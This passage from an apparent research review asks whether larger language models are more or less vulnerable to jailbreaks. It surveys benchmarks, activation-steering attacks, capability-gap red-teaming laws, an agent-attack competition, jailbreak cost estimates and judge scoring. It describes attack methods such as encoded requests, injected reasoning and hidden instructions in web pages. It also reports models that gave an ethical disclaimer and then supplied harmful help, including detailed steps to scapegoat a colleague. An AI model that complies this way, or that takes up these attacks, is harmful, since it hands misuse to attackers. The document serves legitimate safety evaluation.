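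| Unsafe replies, cyber threats | 11.9% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Unsafe replies, hate | 2.7% | 4.9% | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| Shortfall from 100% on older safety tests | 6.7% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Factual questions answered wrongly | 53.6% | 25.8% | 17.3% | 14.4% |

Sampling error cannot explain the rise, because the margin of error on each overall rate is less than two points either way. The small drop from 12B to 27B is within that margin, so the rate seems to rise up to 12B and then level off. From 1B to 27B, unsafe replies became more common in eight of the nine harm categories the team lists. The exception, toxic content, had too few prompts to be informative. On the older tests, the 1B and 27B models had differed by only about one point.

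Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Experiments by Chang and colleagues suggested that retraining alone could produce gaps of up to about 10 points between single models, and the rise here is 8 to 9 points. But their models failed on roughly half of the prompts, and rates near 50% can vary more than rates near 10%. The 10-point threshold is therefore probably too strict for Gemma 3.

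The 1B model refused few harmless requests, so general caution does not seem to explain its low rate of unsafe replies. Ignorance might explain part of it, since the model answered more than half of the factual questions wrongly, and a model that knows little has less harmful information to give. However, this explanation doesn't fit the results well, because wrong answers fell most between 1B and 4B, while unsafe replies rose most between 4B and 12B.

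### A disclaimer followed by compliance

To find out what the larger model did differently, the team read replies to a separate set of harmful prompts. They describe a "disclaimer-then-compliance" pattern, in which the model gives an ethical warning and then supplies the harmful content in full. In one example, a user claimed that all safety limits were off and asked how to manipulate a colleague into taking the blame for a mistake. The 27B model gave a strong disclaimer followed by detailed steps and sample wording, while the 1B model refused outright.

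A reply like the 27B model's would score low for Legitimization and high for Enablement, the two scales that Maple and colleagues use. It would probably also get a low toxicity score because its wording is polite.

The second example is less clear. A user asked how to word a post about an eating disorder so that moderators would leave it up. The 27B model explained what kinds of wording get past automated filters, and the 1B model gave general advice on phrasing. The small model did not refuse, but Deniz and colleagues classed its reply as safe because it contained nothing about avoiding moderation. The model may have been unwilling to help or may not have known how. They do not report how often either kind of reply occurred, so the pattern illustrates the rise in compliance but does not fully explain it.

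The results also call for caution because the published figures for Gemma-3-27B are inconsistent. The team reports that it replied safely to 85.5% of requests in the main results but only 13.5% in a comparison of judges, and they do not explain the difference. No other model's figures differ by more than 26 points. If the lower figure were correct, Gemma-3-27B would be the least safe model in the benchmark, and unsafe replies could rise much more steeply with model size. The comparison omits the smaller Gemma 3 models, so it cannot show how steep the rise is.

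The Gemma 3 models also seem to have answered a different set of requests than the other families did. For cyber threats, their percentages match whole numbers of replies out of 118, while the other models' percentages match whole numbers out of 151. The comparison within Gemma 3 should still hold, since all four sizes fit the same totals, but comparisons with other families are less reliable.

### Other families in the same benchmark

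Most other families in *SSP-Bench* do not show the same pattern as Gemma 3. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models changed little with size, giving unsafe replies to 1.4% of requests at 4B, 1.3% at 9B and 0.9% at 27B. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models, the rate fell from 2.9% at 20B to 0.6% at 120B. The larger GPT-oss model also refused fewer harmless requests (13%, compared with 22% for the smaller one), so its lower unsafe rate did not come from refusing more requests of every kind.

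Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe replies to 48.3% of requests, the highest rate in the main results. The team reports that the 8B Llama 3 model's rate was about 15% lower, but that the 1B and 3B models did not continue the trend. They conclude that safety worsens with size only at the top of the Llama 3 family. The 70B model belongs to a late version of Llama 3, so it may differ from the smaller models in training as well as size.

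The benchmark also gives some evidence on how toxicity and compliance are related. Deniz and colleagues compared its results with an older leaderboard that averages nine safety tests. Seven of these measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two use classifiers, including Perspective API, to measure whether its output contains harmful language. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Tau with the new benchmark was 0.67 for the average of the refusal tests and −0.12 for the average of the language tests, the latter being statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model's rank for harmful language is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will comply with a harmful request.

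### Attacks that small models fail to follow

Tests with more complicated prompts suggest that a lack of skill can protect a model. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Berenstein (2025) found no meaningful correlation between size and resistance to jailbreaks across models from eight major developers. Giskard, the company behind Phare, tested the models in English, French and Spanish with attack techniques that were already public. Resistance varied far more by developer than by model size. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the attacks, while every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than 50%.

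Requests hidden in an encoding were an exception, because less capable models resisted them better than more capable ones. A model has to decode such a request before it can answer, and Berenstein attributes the result to the less capable models' difficulty with decoding. He also suggests that small models may fail to understand complicated role-plays, and calls their occasional lead over larger models "likely a benchmark artifact rather than a genuine safety advantage". The post is not fully consistent, since it elsewhere lists encoded jailbreaks among the tests in which more capable models are safer.

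Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, an undated later page covering more than 50 models, seems to reach a different conclusion. It describes larger models as "generally safer", except when a request is encoded. The two accounts are compatible if the later one summarises all of Phare's tests, which also cover false information, bias and harmful advice. Berenstein had already found that larger models were better at avoiding harmful advice but no better at resisting jailbreaks.

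The wording of the later page supports this reading. Giskard repeats the same statement on its page about bias, although Berenstein had found no relationship between size and bias scores, so the statement is probably a general summary and weak evidence about jailbreaks. The results may also have changed as Giskard added newer models. Giskard sells security testing for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in telling buyers that they cannot rely on a model's size or general ability.

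Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, made a similar observation with a stricter definition of success. They put 60 harmful questions to four Llama models and eight GPT models, using eleven kinds of attack. Their judge removes the irrelevant parts of a reply and counts a success only if the rest shows that the model understood the question and answered it completely. On 330 replies labelled by people, the full judge agreed with the labels 97% of the time, and the version used to score the twelve models agreed 95% of the time. Eight other judging methods agreed between 29% and 81% of the time.

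Under this definition, smaller models sometimes had a lower ASR because they failed to follow complicated instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant replies. One attack, for example, requires a model to unscramble the request and then complete a computer program that answers it, and a small model can fail at either step without refusing.

Huang and colleagues say this can happen, but they do not present it as a steady trend. They show more clearly that newer models had lower attack success rates. The study offers a plausible explanation for some upward trends, but it does not measure how strong the effect is, because most of the GPT models have no published size.

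### Harmful text in a model's own reasoning

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found that whether larger models comply more or less can depend on where the harmful text appears. They mainly studied the R1-Distill family of reasoning models, at five sizes from 7B to 70B, and also tested two other reasoning families, s1.1 and LG's EXAONE Deep, each at three sizes up to 32B.

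The first experiments involved no harmful requests. The researchers gave each model a question in mathematics, science or programming, supplied the beginning of its reasoning, and let it continue. When the supplied text was the first tenth of someone else's reasoning about an unrelated question, larger models had more trouble returning to their own question. The smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

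When asked directly whether the inserted reasoning addressed the question, larger models were better than smaller ones at recognising that it did not. Yet in 28 of the 30 failures by the 70B model that the team read, the model continued in the direction of the inserted reasoning.

For the harmful version, the researchers took 200 requests from *HarmBench* and wrote ten short jailbreak texts. The user's message contained a harmless question, and the harmful request and jailbreak text appeared in the model's reasoning. A judge recorded whether the model answered the harmful request, refused it or returned to the harmless question. In all three families, the smallest model gave the fewest harmful answers and was the most likely to return to the harmless question.

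The researchers then put the same harmful requests in the user's message, with nearly the same jailbreak text. This time, the larger R1-Distill models resisted better than the smaller ones, whereas in the earlier test the larger models were more vulnerable.

This comparison has two limits. DeepSeek built the 8B and 70B R1-Distill models on Llama and the others on Qwen2.5. The difference in base models cannot explain why the trend reversed within the series, however, and the smallest model also resisted best in the other two families. The attack is also unusual, because most users cannot write inside a commercial model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful text could still enter the reasoning indirectly, for example when a model searches the web while reasoning.

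The result is similar to that of the early Gopher experiments, in which larger base models wrote continuations that matched toxic prompts more closely. In both cases, larger models seem to follow the text in their context more closely. The trend may differ when the instructions are in a user's message, because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests from users but rarely teaches them to distrust text that looks like their own reasoning.

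### DeepSeek's distilled models from 1.5B to 32B

More conventional attacks on the R1-Distill series mostly succeeded more often against larger models. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models with requests and judges from *HarmBench*. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the four models built on Qwen2.5 and describes each attack by what it requires the model to do.

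| What the model has to do | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a plain request | 34.4% | 40.9% | 41.6% | 40.0% |
| Follow a jailbreak text written by users | 30.7% | 39.1% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Read a word drawn in text characters | 32.8% | 40.9% | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| Answer a request that another model reworded repeatedly | 27.8% | 30.9% | 34.4% | 36.7% |
| Answer a request that another model reworded once | 35.8% | 40.4% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
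| Respond to persuasion | 15.9% | 20.6% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Process a string of tokens found by automated search | 33.4% | 43.1% | 35.9% | 55.3% |
| Continue reasoning that the attacker supplies | 35.5% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

ASR was higher at 32B than at 1.5B in seven of the eight rows. In several of them, most of the rise came between 1.5B and 7B. For example, the ASR for user-written jailbreaks rose by 8.4 points from 1.5B to 7B but by only 2.1 points from 7B to 32B. Two attacks, the automated search (whose results were erratic) and the attack that supplies reasoning, had further increases above 7B that the margin of error would not easily explain. That margin is about five points for each figure, assuming a set of 320 requests, which is consistent with the reported percentages. The attack that supplies reasoning resembles the one to which Yang and colleagues found larger models more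 vulnerable.

These figures are weak evidence on whether attacks increase compliance more in larger models, because models of every size already complied with more than a third of plain requests. At 32B, user-written jailbreaks succeeded 41.2% of the time, barely more than the 40.0% for plain requests. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers of many open models, including DeepSeek, put less effort into safety training than OpenAI did. They also report identical figures for two different attacks. At least one set must be wrong, so the table above omits both.

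By contrast, GPT-4 generally complied less often than GPT-3.5 in their tests. Two versions of GPT-4 complied with 20.9% and 9.7% of plain requests, and two versions of GPT-3.5 complied with 22.2% and 33.8%. With user-written jailbreaks, the rates were 12.1% and 2.6% for GPT-4 and 24.7% and 3.1% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was not safer under every attack, but it was not more obedient than GPT-3.5 under these jailbreaks, as it had been in *DecodingTrust*. The two studies used different requests and model versions, and OpenAI had time to improve its safety training between versions.

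### Altering the model instead of the prompt

A different kind of audit weakens a model's refusals from the inside. Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, compared a small and a large model in each of four families. They did not use jailbreak texts. Instead, they looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that was associated with jailbreaking, and strengthened it while the model answered plain harmful requests. In simplified form, the change to a layer of the model is

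**h′ = h + ε × v**

where h is the layer's normal activity, v is the pattern and ε sets the strength of the change. If ε is too low, the model still refuses. If it is too high, the model writes gibberish. The researchers used ten requests to find the value between these extremes that produced the most compliance, then tested the model on 100 others.

Larger models complied more under two methods. Universal steering changes every layer of the model, and representation engineering changes only the layers that seem most relevant. The table gives the share of the 100 requests that each model complied with.

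| Family | Sizes | Universal steering: smaller, larger | Representation engineering: smaller, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 86%, 91% | 57%, 83% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 32B | 2%, 57% | 59%, 82% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8B, 14B | 1%, 55% | 67%, 0% |
| GPT-oss | 20B, 120B | 94%, 0% | 76%, 0% |

The larger model was more vulnerable with both methods in Llama 3 and Qwen3, and less vulnerable with both in GPT-oss. In Phi-4, which model was more vulnerable depended on the method. The GPT-oss result agrees with *SSP-Bench*, where the 120B model was also safer. The Llama result is a weaker match, because the five-point gap with universal steering is within the margin of error for 100 requests.

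The audit cannot show whether larger models follow adversarial instructions more readily, because its requests contained none. Its results may better reflect what a model can produce once it no longer refuses. A 0.6B model, for example, might start writing gibberish before it can give a useful answer. But the judge, xAI's Grok-4, did not always require a useful answer. It counted one Qwen3-0.6B reply as compliance even though the reply amounted to advice to make counterfeit money by using fake money. A stricter judge would have lowered some of the small models' scores and probably widened the gap between small and large Qwen3 models.

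### What the rising results have in common

Most of the upward trends come from tests in which a harmful answer takes some skill. The model has to decode a request, keep track of a long set of instructions, continue an argument or know enough to give useful advice. Small models are worse at all of these, which lowers their attack success rate (ASR) even when they do not refuse. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found a link between exam results and compliance under sophisticated attacks.

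The rises also occur mainly in families that refuse inconsistently. Gemma 3, Llama 3 and the R1-Distill models all gave harmful replies fairly often, at least at their larger sizes. The Qwen3.5 and GPT-oss models in *SSP-Bench* gave unsafe replies less than 3% of the time at every size, and their rates stayed flat or fell as size increased. Greater skill can add little harm when a model refuses nearly every harmful request. The steering audit is consistent with this, since GPT-oss-120B never complied even when the researchers interfered with its internal activity.

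In many of these tests, compliance peaks or levels off as models get larger. Gemma 3's compliance peaked at 12B, and the success rate of user-written jailbreaks against the R1-Distill models rose little above 7B. Comparing only the smallest and largest models would hide this pattern, and comparing only models above 12B might miss the rise. Studies that cover different size ranges can therefore disagree about the trend even when their measurements are sound.

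Lack of skill does not explain every case in which a smaller model complies less. The 1B Gemma model correctly interpreted the request about manipulating a colleague and named the harm in its refusal. The 27B model also recognised the harm but complied.

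## Attackers that adapt, and deployed systems

Fixed templates, like those in Pal's audit, test only one level of attack, because a determined attacker reads each refusal and tries something else. When the attacker is another language model, larger and more capable targets are usually harder to break, which is evidence against the claim that compliance rises with size. However, the attacker's ability also matters, and a large competition in which people attacked AI agents found little connection between size and robustness. Rankings of commercial systems provide almost no evidence about the effect of size, because developers rarely publish model sizes and usually run filters outside the model.

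### The gap between attacker and target

Developers look for weaknesses in a model by attacking it themselves, a practice known as red-teaming. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the target is more capable than the red-teamer. They used language models as attackers. Like a human red-teamer, the attacking model writes a prompt, reads the reply and adjusts its next attempt. The researchers tested more than 500 pairings of 22 attackers and 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training, because an aligned model may refuse to write a jailbreak.

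They measured capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. Capability is not the same as size. The two usually rise together within a family, but a recent small model can outscore an older one with many times as many parameters. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' scores on a log-odds scale:

**gap = ln( a / (1 − a) ) − ln( t / (1 − t) )**

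where a is the attacker's score and t is the target's. The log-odds scale gives more weight to differences near the top of the exam. A rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of mistakes, counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. An attacker that scores 50% against a target that scores 73% has a gap of about −1. If the two models swap roles, the gap is about +1.

Panfilov and colleagues then related the gap to the ASR, also in log-odds:

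**ln( ASR / (1 − ASR) ) = k × gap + b**

This is a straight line in log-odds and an S-shaped curve in percentages. The median line across the targets has a slope k of 1.73 and an intercept b of −0.79. When attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is zero, so the log-odds of success are −0.79. That gives odds of e^−0.79, or 0.45, and an ASR of 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or 31%. At a gap of −1, the log-odds fall to −2.52 and the ASR to about 7%.

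Panfilov and colleagues report that more capable models were better attackers, and that attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success was also linked to high scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, which they take as a reason to measure how persuasive and manipulative models are.

The sharp drop is the result that bears on size. If larger models complied more because they follow instructions better, a more capable target should be easier to break, but the study found the opposite. The slope is weaker evidence about targets than it may seem, because each line describes a single target and the gap along it changes only with the attacker. The slope therefore shows how much a better attacker helps. Testing whether a better target resists more requires comparing the lines of different targets, which also differ in developer, age and safety training.

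The early Llama models do not fit the general pattern, and their safety training is a likely reason. Llama 2 Chat resisted nearly all the user-written jailbreaks in *HarmBench*, although newer models are far more capable.

The curve also implies that an unchanged model can become less safe as attackers improve. On the median line, a target that scores 50% would have an ASR of 31% against an equally capable attacker and about 72% against one that scores 73%. Panfilov and colleagues warn that better open models will increase the risk to existing systems for this reason. They also expect human red-teamers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, to become less effective against future models. That prediction extends the curve to people, although all the attackers used to produce it were language models.

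### Attackers and targets from 0.6B to 120B

Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, measured model size by parameter count. They ran more than 6,000 multi-turn conversations in which one model tried to get harmful material from another. The models ranged from 0.6B to 120B parameters, and the tasks came from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. Three language models scored each conversation for harm and refusal.

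The researchers compared the average harm score with the logarithm of the ratio of attacker size to target size. On this scale, a 32B attacker paired with an 8B target (a ratio of 4) is as far above zero as the reverse pairing (a ratio of ¼) is below it. Average harm rose with the ratio. The correlation was 0.51, so relative size accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

Relative size depends on both the attacker and the target, so the result is hard to apply to targets alone. If larger attackers did more damage and the target's size made no difference, harm would still rise with the attacker-to-target size ratio. The study gives some reason to suspect this, because average harm varied more across attackers (a variance of 0.18) than across targets (0.10). Nathanson and colleagues conclude that attackers contributed more to the outcome.

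Many of the differences between attackers came from their willingness to attack. Attackers that refused more often caused much less harm, with a rank correlation of −0.93. In the study by Nathanson and colleagues, the effect of an attacker's size is therefore mixed up with how its developer trained it to behave. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the attackers' safety training. Nathanson and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and ask for more controlled experiments.

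A third test, *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), allows a cleaner comparison of targets because it used the same attack method on all of them. The attack evolves over repeated attempts, and GPT-oss-120B was consistently more robust to it than GPT-oss-20B. The 120B model had also been safer in *SSP-Bench* and in the steering audit by Agarwal and colleagues, so three quite different methods gave the same ranking within this family. The pattern did not hold across families. Llama 3.1 70B was more vulnerable than GPT-oss-20B, which the paper attributes to differences in alignment.

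In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), an optimised attack eventually broke all 40 models tested, but it generally needed more rounds against the larger models in the 12 families. In Qwen2.5, the average rose from about 2 rounds at 0.5B to 56 at 32B. The ASR at the end of such a test would be 100% at every size, so when attackers can keep trying, measuring the effort they need can reveal a size trend that the ASR does not show.

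### A public competition against AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest test with human attackers, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending messages or buying things. The security company Gray Swan hosted the competition, which offered $171,800 in prizes and had the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. Competitors attacked 22 models from eight developers in 44 simulated workplaces, such as a medical office with patient records. They did not know which model they were attacking, but they could see at once whether an attempt had worked, so they could adapt quickly.

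More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The paper reports a higher average attack success rate, 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions instead of individual attempts. Every model showed each type of forbidden behaviour it was tested for at least once.

In the competition, robustness had only a limited correlation with model size or capability. Models that scored higher on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but individual models often departed from this trend. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, was not proportionally more robust.

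OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the comparison relies on an estimate. The comparison is still useful because OpenAI developed both. Attacks that worked on one often worked on the other, which suggests that they shared weaknesses despite the difference in size. Extra computation at the time of answering was not a reliable defense either. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

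The weak correlation fits the direction of the capability-gap curve but not its steepness. One possible reason is that all 22 models were among the best available at the time, and a narrow range of capability makes any relationship harder to detect. The type of attack may also matter. Attacks that gave the agent instructions directly had an average ASR of 5.7%, while those that hid instructions in material the agent would read while working, such as a web page or an email, averaged 27.1%. An attacker who hides instructions does not have to persuade the model of anything, so a target's advantage in capability may help it less.

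The organisers also warn that OpenAI's o3 may have an inflated ASR because it joined the competition late, after attackers had practised for weeks. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, a live competition can therefore test some models against more practised attackers than others.

To compare models, the organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per type of forbidden behaviour, the models broke the rules for between 20% and 60% of behaviours, and with ten attacks, most models broke them for close to 100%. A study that allowed many attempts might therefore find no relationship between size and robustness because almost every model had failed.

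### The cost of breaking a deployed system

One way around this problem is to estimate the resources a successful attack requires. Howe and colleagues had measured the computing power needed to successfully attack models they trained themselves. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the dollar cost of a successful attack on commercial systems. They work at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests the safety of AI systems.

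The researchers collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. A program combined them at random to make 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500 combinations. The researchers first tested the combinations on small samples of harmful requests, and only those that passed went on to the full set of 360. The set had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, or at least 55 of the 72.

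The main results come from July 2026. The cost is the average amount an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
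| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

In simplified form, the estimate is

**cost of finding one ≈ cost of testing one combination ÷ share of combinations that work**

About one random combination in 16 worked against Grok 4.5, so the published estimate of $58 works out to roughly $3.65 per combination tried. About one in 56 worked against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the estimate of $278 works out to about $5 each. These unit costs are rough because the published estimates also correct for jailbreaks that largely duplicate one another.

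The researchers found no universal jailbreak for two of the systems, so they could not calculate an average cost and instead estimated the least that an attacker would probably have to spend. If one random combination in about 330 worked, a search of 1,000 would still find none that worked about 5% of the time. A universal jailbreak may therefore exist for either system, and the $14,000 is a lower limit that depends on how long the researchers searched.

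The measure depends on the attacker's method as well as on the system. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies because running them on so many combinations would have cost too much, but they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems. Their test is therefore less demanding than the agent competition, though broader than a set of fixed templates. An expert who knew which building blocks tend to work found far more jailbreaks than the random search, without tailoring them to any one system.

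The judge's errors probably make the counts too low. Timm and colleagues counted a success only when three automated scores agreed, and they checked 600 replies by hand. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of the real ones. If it missed the same share for every jailbreak, one that worked on all the requests would score only about 76%, barely above the threshold. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, such a jailbreak would score 67% and not count. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, some combinations may have come close even where the table shows zero.

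FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 drew harmful information from every domain. But in the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and most of the jailbreaks that the random search found worked in only one. The cheapest domain for Grok 4.5 was cyberattacks, at $24.

None of the four systems has a published size, but a comparison of two Grok versions suggests that the developer's choices matter more than size. The expert's combinations produced ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed similar or rose. Safety training or a filter aimed at biology could easily remove the weaknesses in just that domain, whereas a change in size alone probably would not.

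### Filters outside the model

A commercial system usually includes more than a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists three kinds of safeguard: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning before it answers. Only the refusal training is part of the model itself. A filter is often a separate, smaller model that the developer can replace without changing the main one.

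A harmful reply reaches the user only if it gets past every layer. With one filter on each side of the model, the probability is

**P(harmful reply) = P(request passes the input filter) × P(model complies) × P(reply passes the output filter)**

where each probability applies to what has passed the step before. An outside tester usually sees only the product. Suppose a large model complies with 40% of wrapped requests, but its filters stop 95% of the harmful replies. The system's ASR is 2%. A small model that complies with 10% and has no filters gives its system an ASR of 10%. The system with the large model would rank as five times safer, although its model complies four times as often.

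Filters could also make robustness appear to depend on model size when it doesn't. Larger systems would look more robust if the companies with the largest models also spent the most on filters. The reverse could happen if companies added filters only to the models they considered most dangerous. An outsider who doesn't know what filters are in place can't tell these cases from a real effect of size.

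*RefusalBench* shows that refusal rates can depend heavily on the service through which users reach a model. In May 2026, it tested 19 leading models on the same biology research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the others, though the more cautious of two margins of error runs from about 6 to 78. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% carried the same code for a safety policy decision. The study therefore attributes the difference to the service and not to the model's weights.

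Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduced the Safety Index, a ranking that combines five evaluations, one of which uses common adversarial techniques. The score rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals, so a model cannot get the top score by refusing everything. The index also distinguishes between refusals that the model writes and blocks that the service imposes.

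Even with this distinction, an evaluator cannot tell how the model would behave alone. Suppose a service blocks 80 of 100 harmful requests before they reach the model, which then refuses 15 of the remaining 20 and answers five. Without the filter, the model might have answered as few as five of the 100 or as many as 85. The 20 requests that reached it are also a biased sample, because the filter has probably removed the most obvious ones. If a filter blocks the output instead, the model may already have complied with the request.

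The Safety Index tests proprietary models on their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. This suits Artificial Analysis's aim of imitating what a motivated attacker would face, but it means that comparing the two groups compares complete systems with models without filters. Comparing open-weight models from one family would avoid this problem because none has a filter, and their sizes are public.

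Other current rankings have the same limit. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will obtain help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Both have closed weights, and the figures measure their safeguards as a whole. F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, compared capability with security in July. The latest flagship models had average capability scores between about 38% and 53%, but their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Capability therefore predicts little about the security of these products, though the scores do not separate the effect of the models from that of their filters.

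FAR.AI argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish safety results from before and after adding safeguards. In its own tests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous chemistry requests and o1 with less than 15%, although the two OpenAI models had similar knowledge of chemistry. The most useful results for studying the effect of size would come from safety-trained models of several known sizes, run without filters. Developers could produce these results for their own model families, but outsiders can do so only for open-weight models.

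## How scoring can create or reverse a size trend

The same replies can show compliance rising or falling with model size, depending on how a judge scores them. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used two automated judges to score the same jailbreak replies from two Qwen2.5 models. The larger model looked safer under one judge and less safe under the other. This problem especially affects comparisons between sizes because small models write more of the muddled replies that judges score differently.

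Scoring can reverse a size trend. Suppose an auditor sends the same 100 wrapped requests to a small model and a large one.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 30 | 40 |
| Incoherent replies | 30 | 0 |
| Refusals | 40 | 60 |
| ASR if every non-refusal counts | 60% | 40% |
| ASR if only harmful content counts | 30% | 40% |
| ASR if incoherent replies are left out | 43% | 40% |

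The large model looks 20 points safer if the judge counts every non-refusal, but 10 points less safe if the judge requires harmful content. Chang and colleagues left out incoherent replies. Doing the same here means dividing the small model's 30 harmful replies by 70, which makes the two models nearly equal. All of these rules are defensible. Someone worried about what an attacker can obtain would count harmful content, while someone studying a model's tendency to refuse might leave out incoherent replies.

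### Seven models and two judges

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested seven open models from five developers and found that the most vulnerable model depended on which judge scored the responses. Each model responded once to each of 250 harmful prompts. Fifty were plain requests, and the rest used role-play, hypothetical framing, orders to ignore safety rules, or disguises such as codes and odd spellings.

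The study's rule-based judge checks each reply against a list of common refusal phrases. Any match counts as a refusal, as does any reply under 50 characters long, and every other reply counts as a success. The content judge, a language model called Phi-4 14B, labels each reply as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The main measure counts both harmful and partly harmful replies as successes.

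| Model | Parameters | Rule-based judge | Content judge, harmful or partly harmful | Content judge, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

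Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable model under the rule-based judge but the second safest under the content judge, where Mistral-7B was the most vulnerable. Much of this difference arose because the rule-based judge's list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals with curly ones. At least 80 of its 472 successes were such refusals, 49 from Llama-3.1-8B and 31 from Llama-3.2-3B. Excluding them from the successes lowers the attack success rate from 40.8% to 21.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.6% to 27.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, which makes Mistral-7B the most vulnerable model under both judges.

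The rule-based judge also counted many replies as successes when the model had tried and failed to decode a disguised request. It may have missed harmful replies from Mistral-7B, which complied with 16% of plain requests according to the rule-based judge and 46% according to the content judge. Replies that contain a refusal phrase but then give harmful help would produce this kind of gap.

The content judge received only the first 500 characters of each reply, because the team had not stored the rest. The judge, Phi-4, is also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own replies, and other research has found that model judges can favour their own output. The team decided to count partly harmful replies as successes after seeing the content judge's results. This greatly affects the result for disguised requests, where 62.3% of replies counted as successes but only 7.1% were fully harmful.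 A preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did, and the team has not yet validated either judge against human labels.

### Why seven models cannot settle the question

The study reports a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR (p = 0.12). This rank correlation would be −1 if every larger model had a lower ASR. The p-value means that if size were unrelated to ASR, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in eight.

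The correlation of −0.64 between model size and ASR is inconclusive, though the team concludes that size does not predict robustness. Its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.94 to 0.22, which includes both a nearly perfect fall in ASR with size and a slight rise. With seven models, a correlation must reach about ±0.79 to be statistically significant. The same correlation across fifteen models would have a p-value of about 0.01. Single models also affect the result considerably, and leaving out Mistral-7B weakens the correlation to −0.52.

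Changing how the same 1,750 replies are scored moves the correlation with model size even more. Calculated from the table, the correlation is −0.63 under the rule-based judge, an uncertain fall with size. Removing the 80 refusals with curly apostrophes strengthens it to −0.87, which would be significant. Counting only the replies that the content judge rated fully harmful gives a weak positive correlation of 0.32, but that figure depends on just 45 replies, 22 of them from Mistral-7B.

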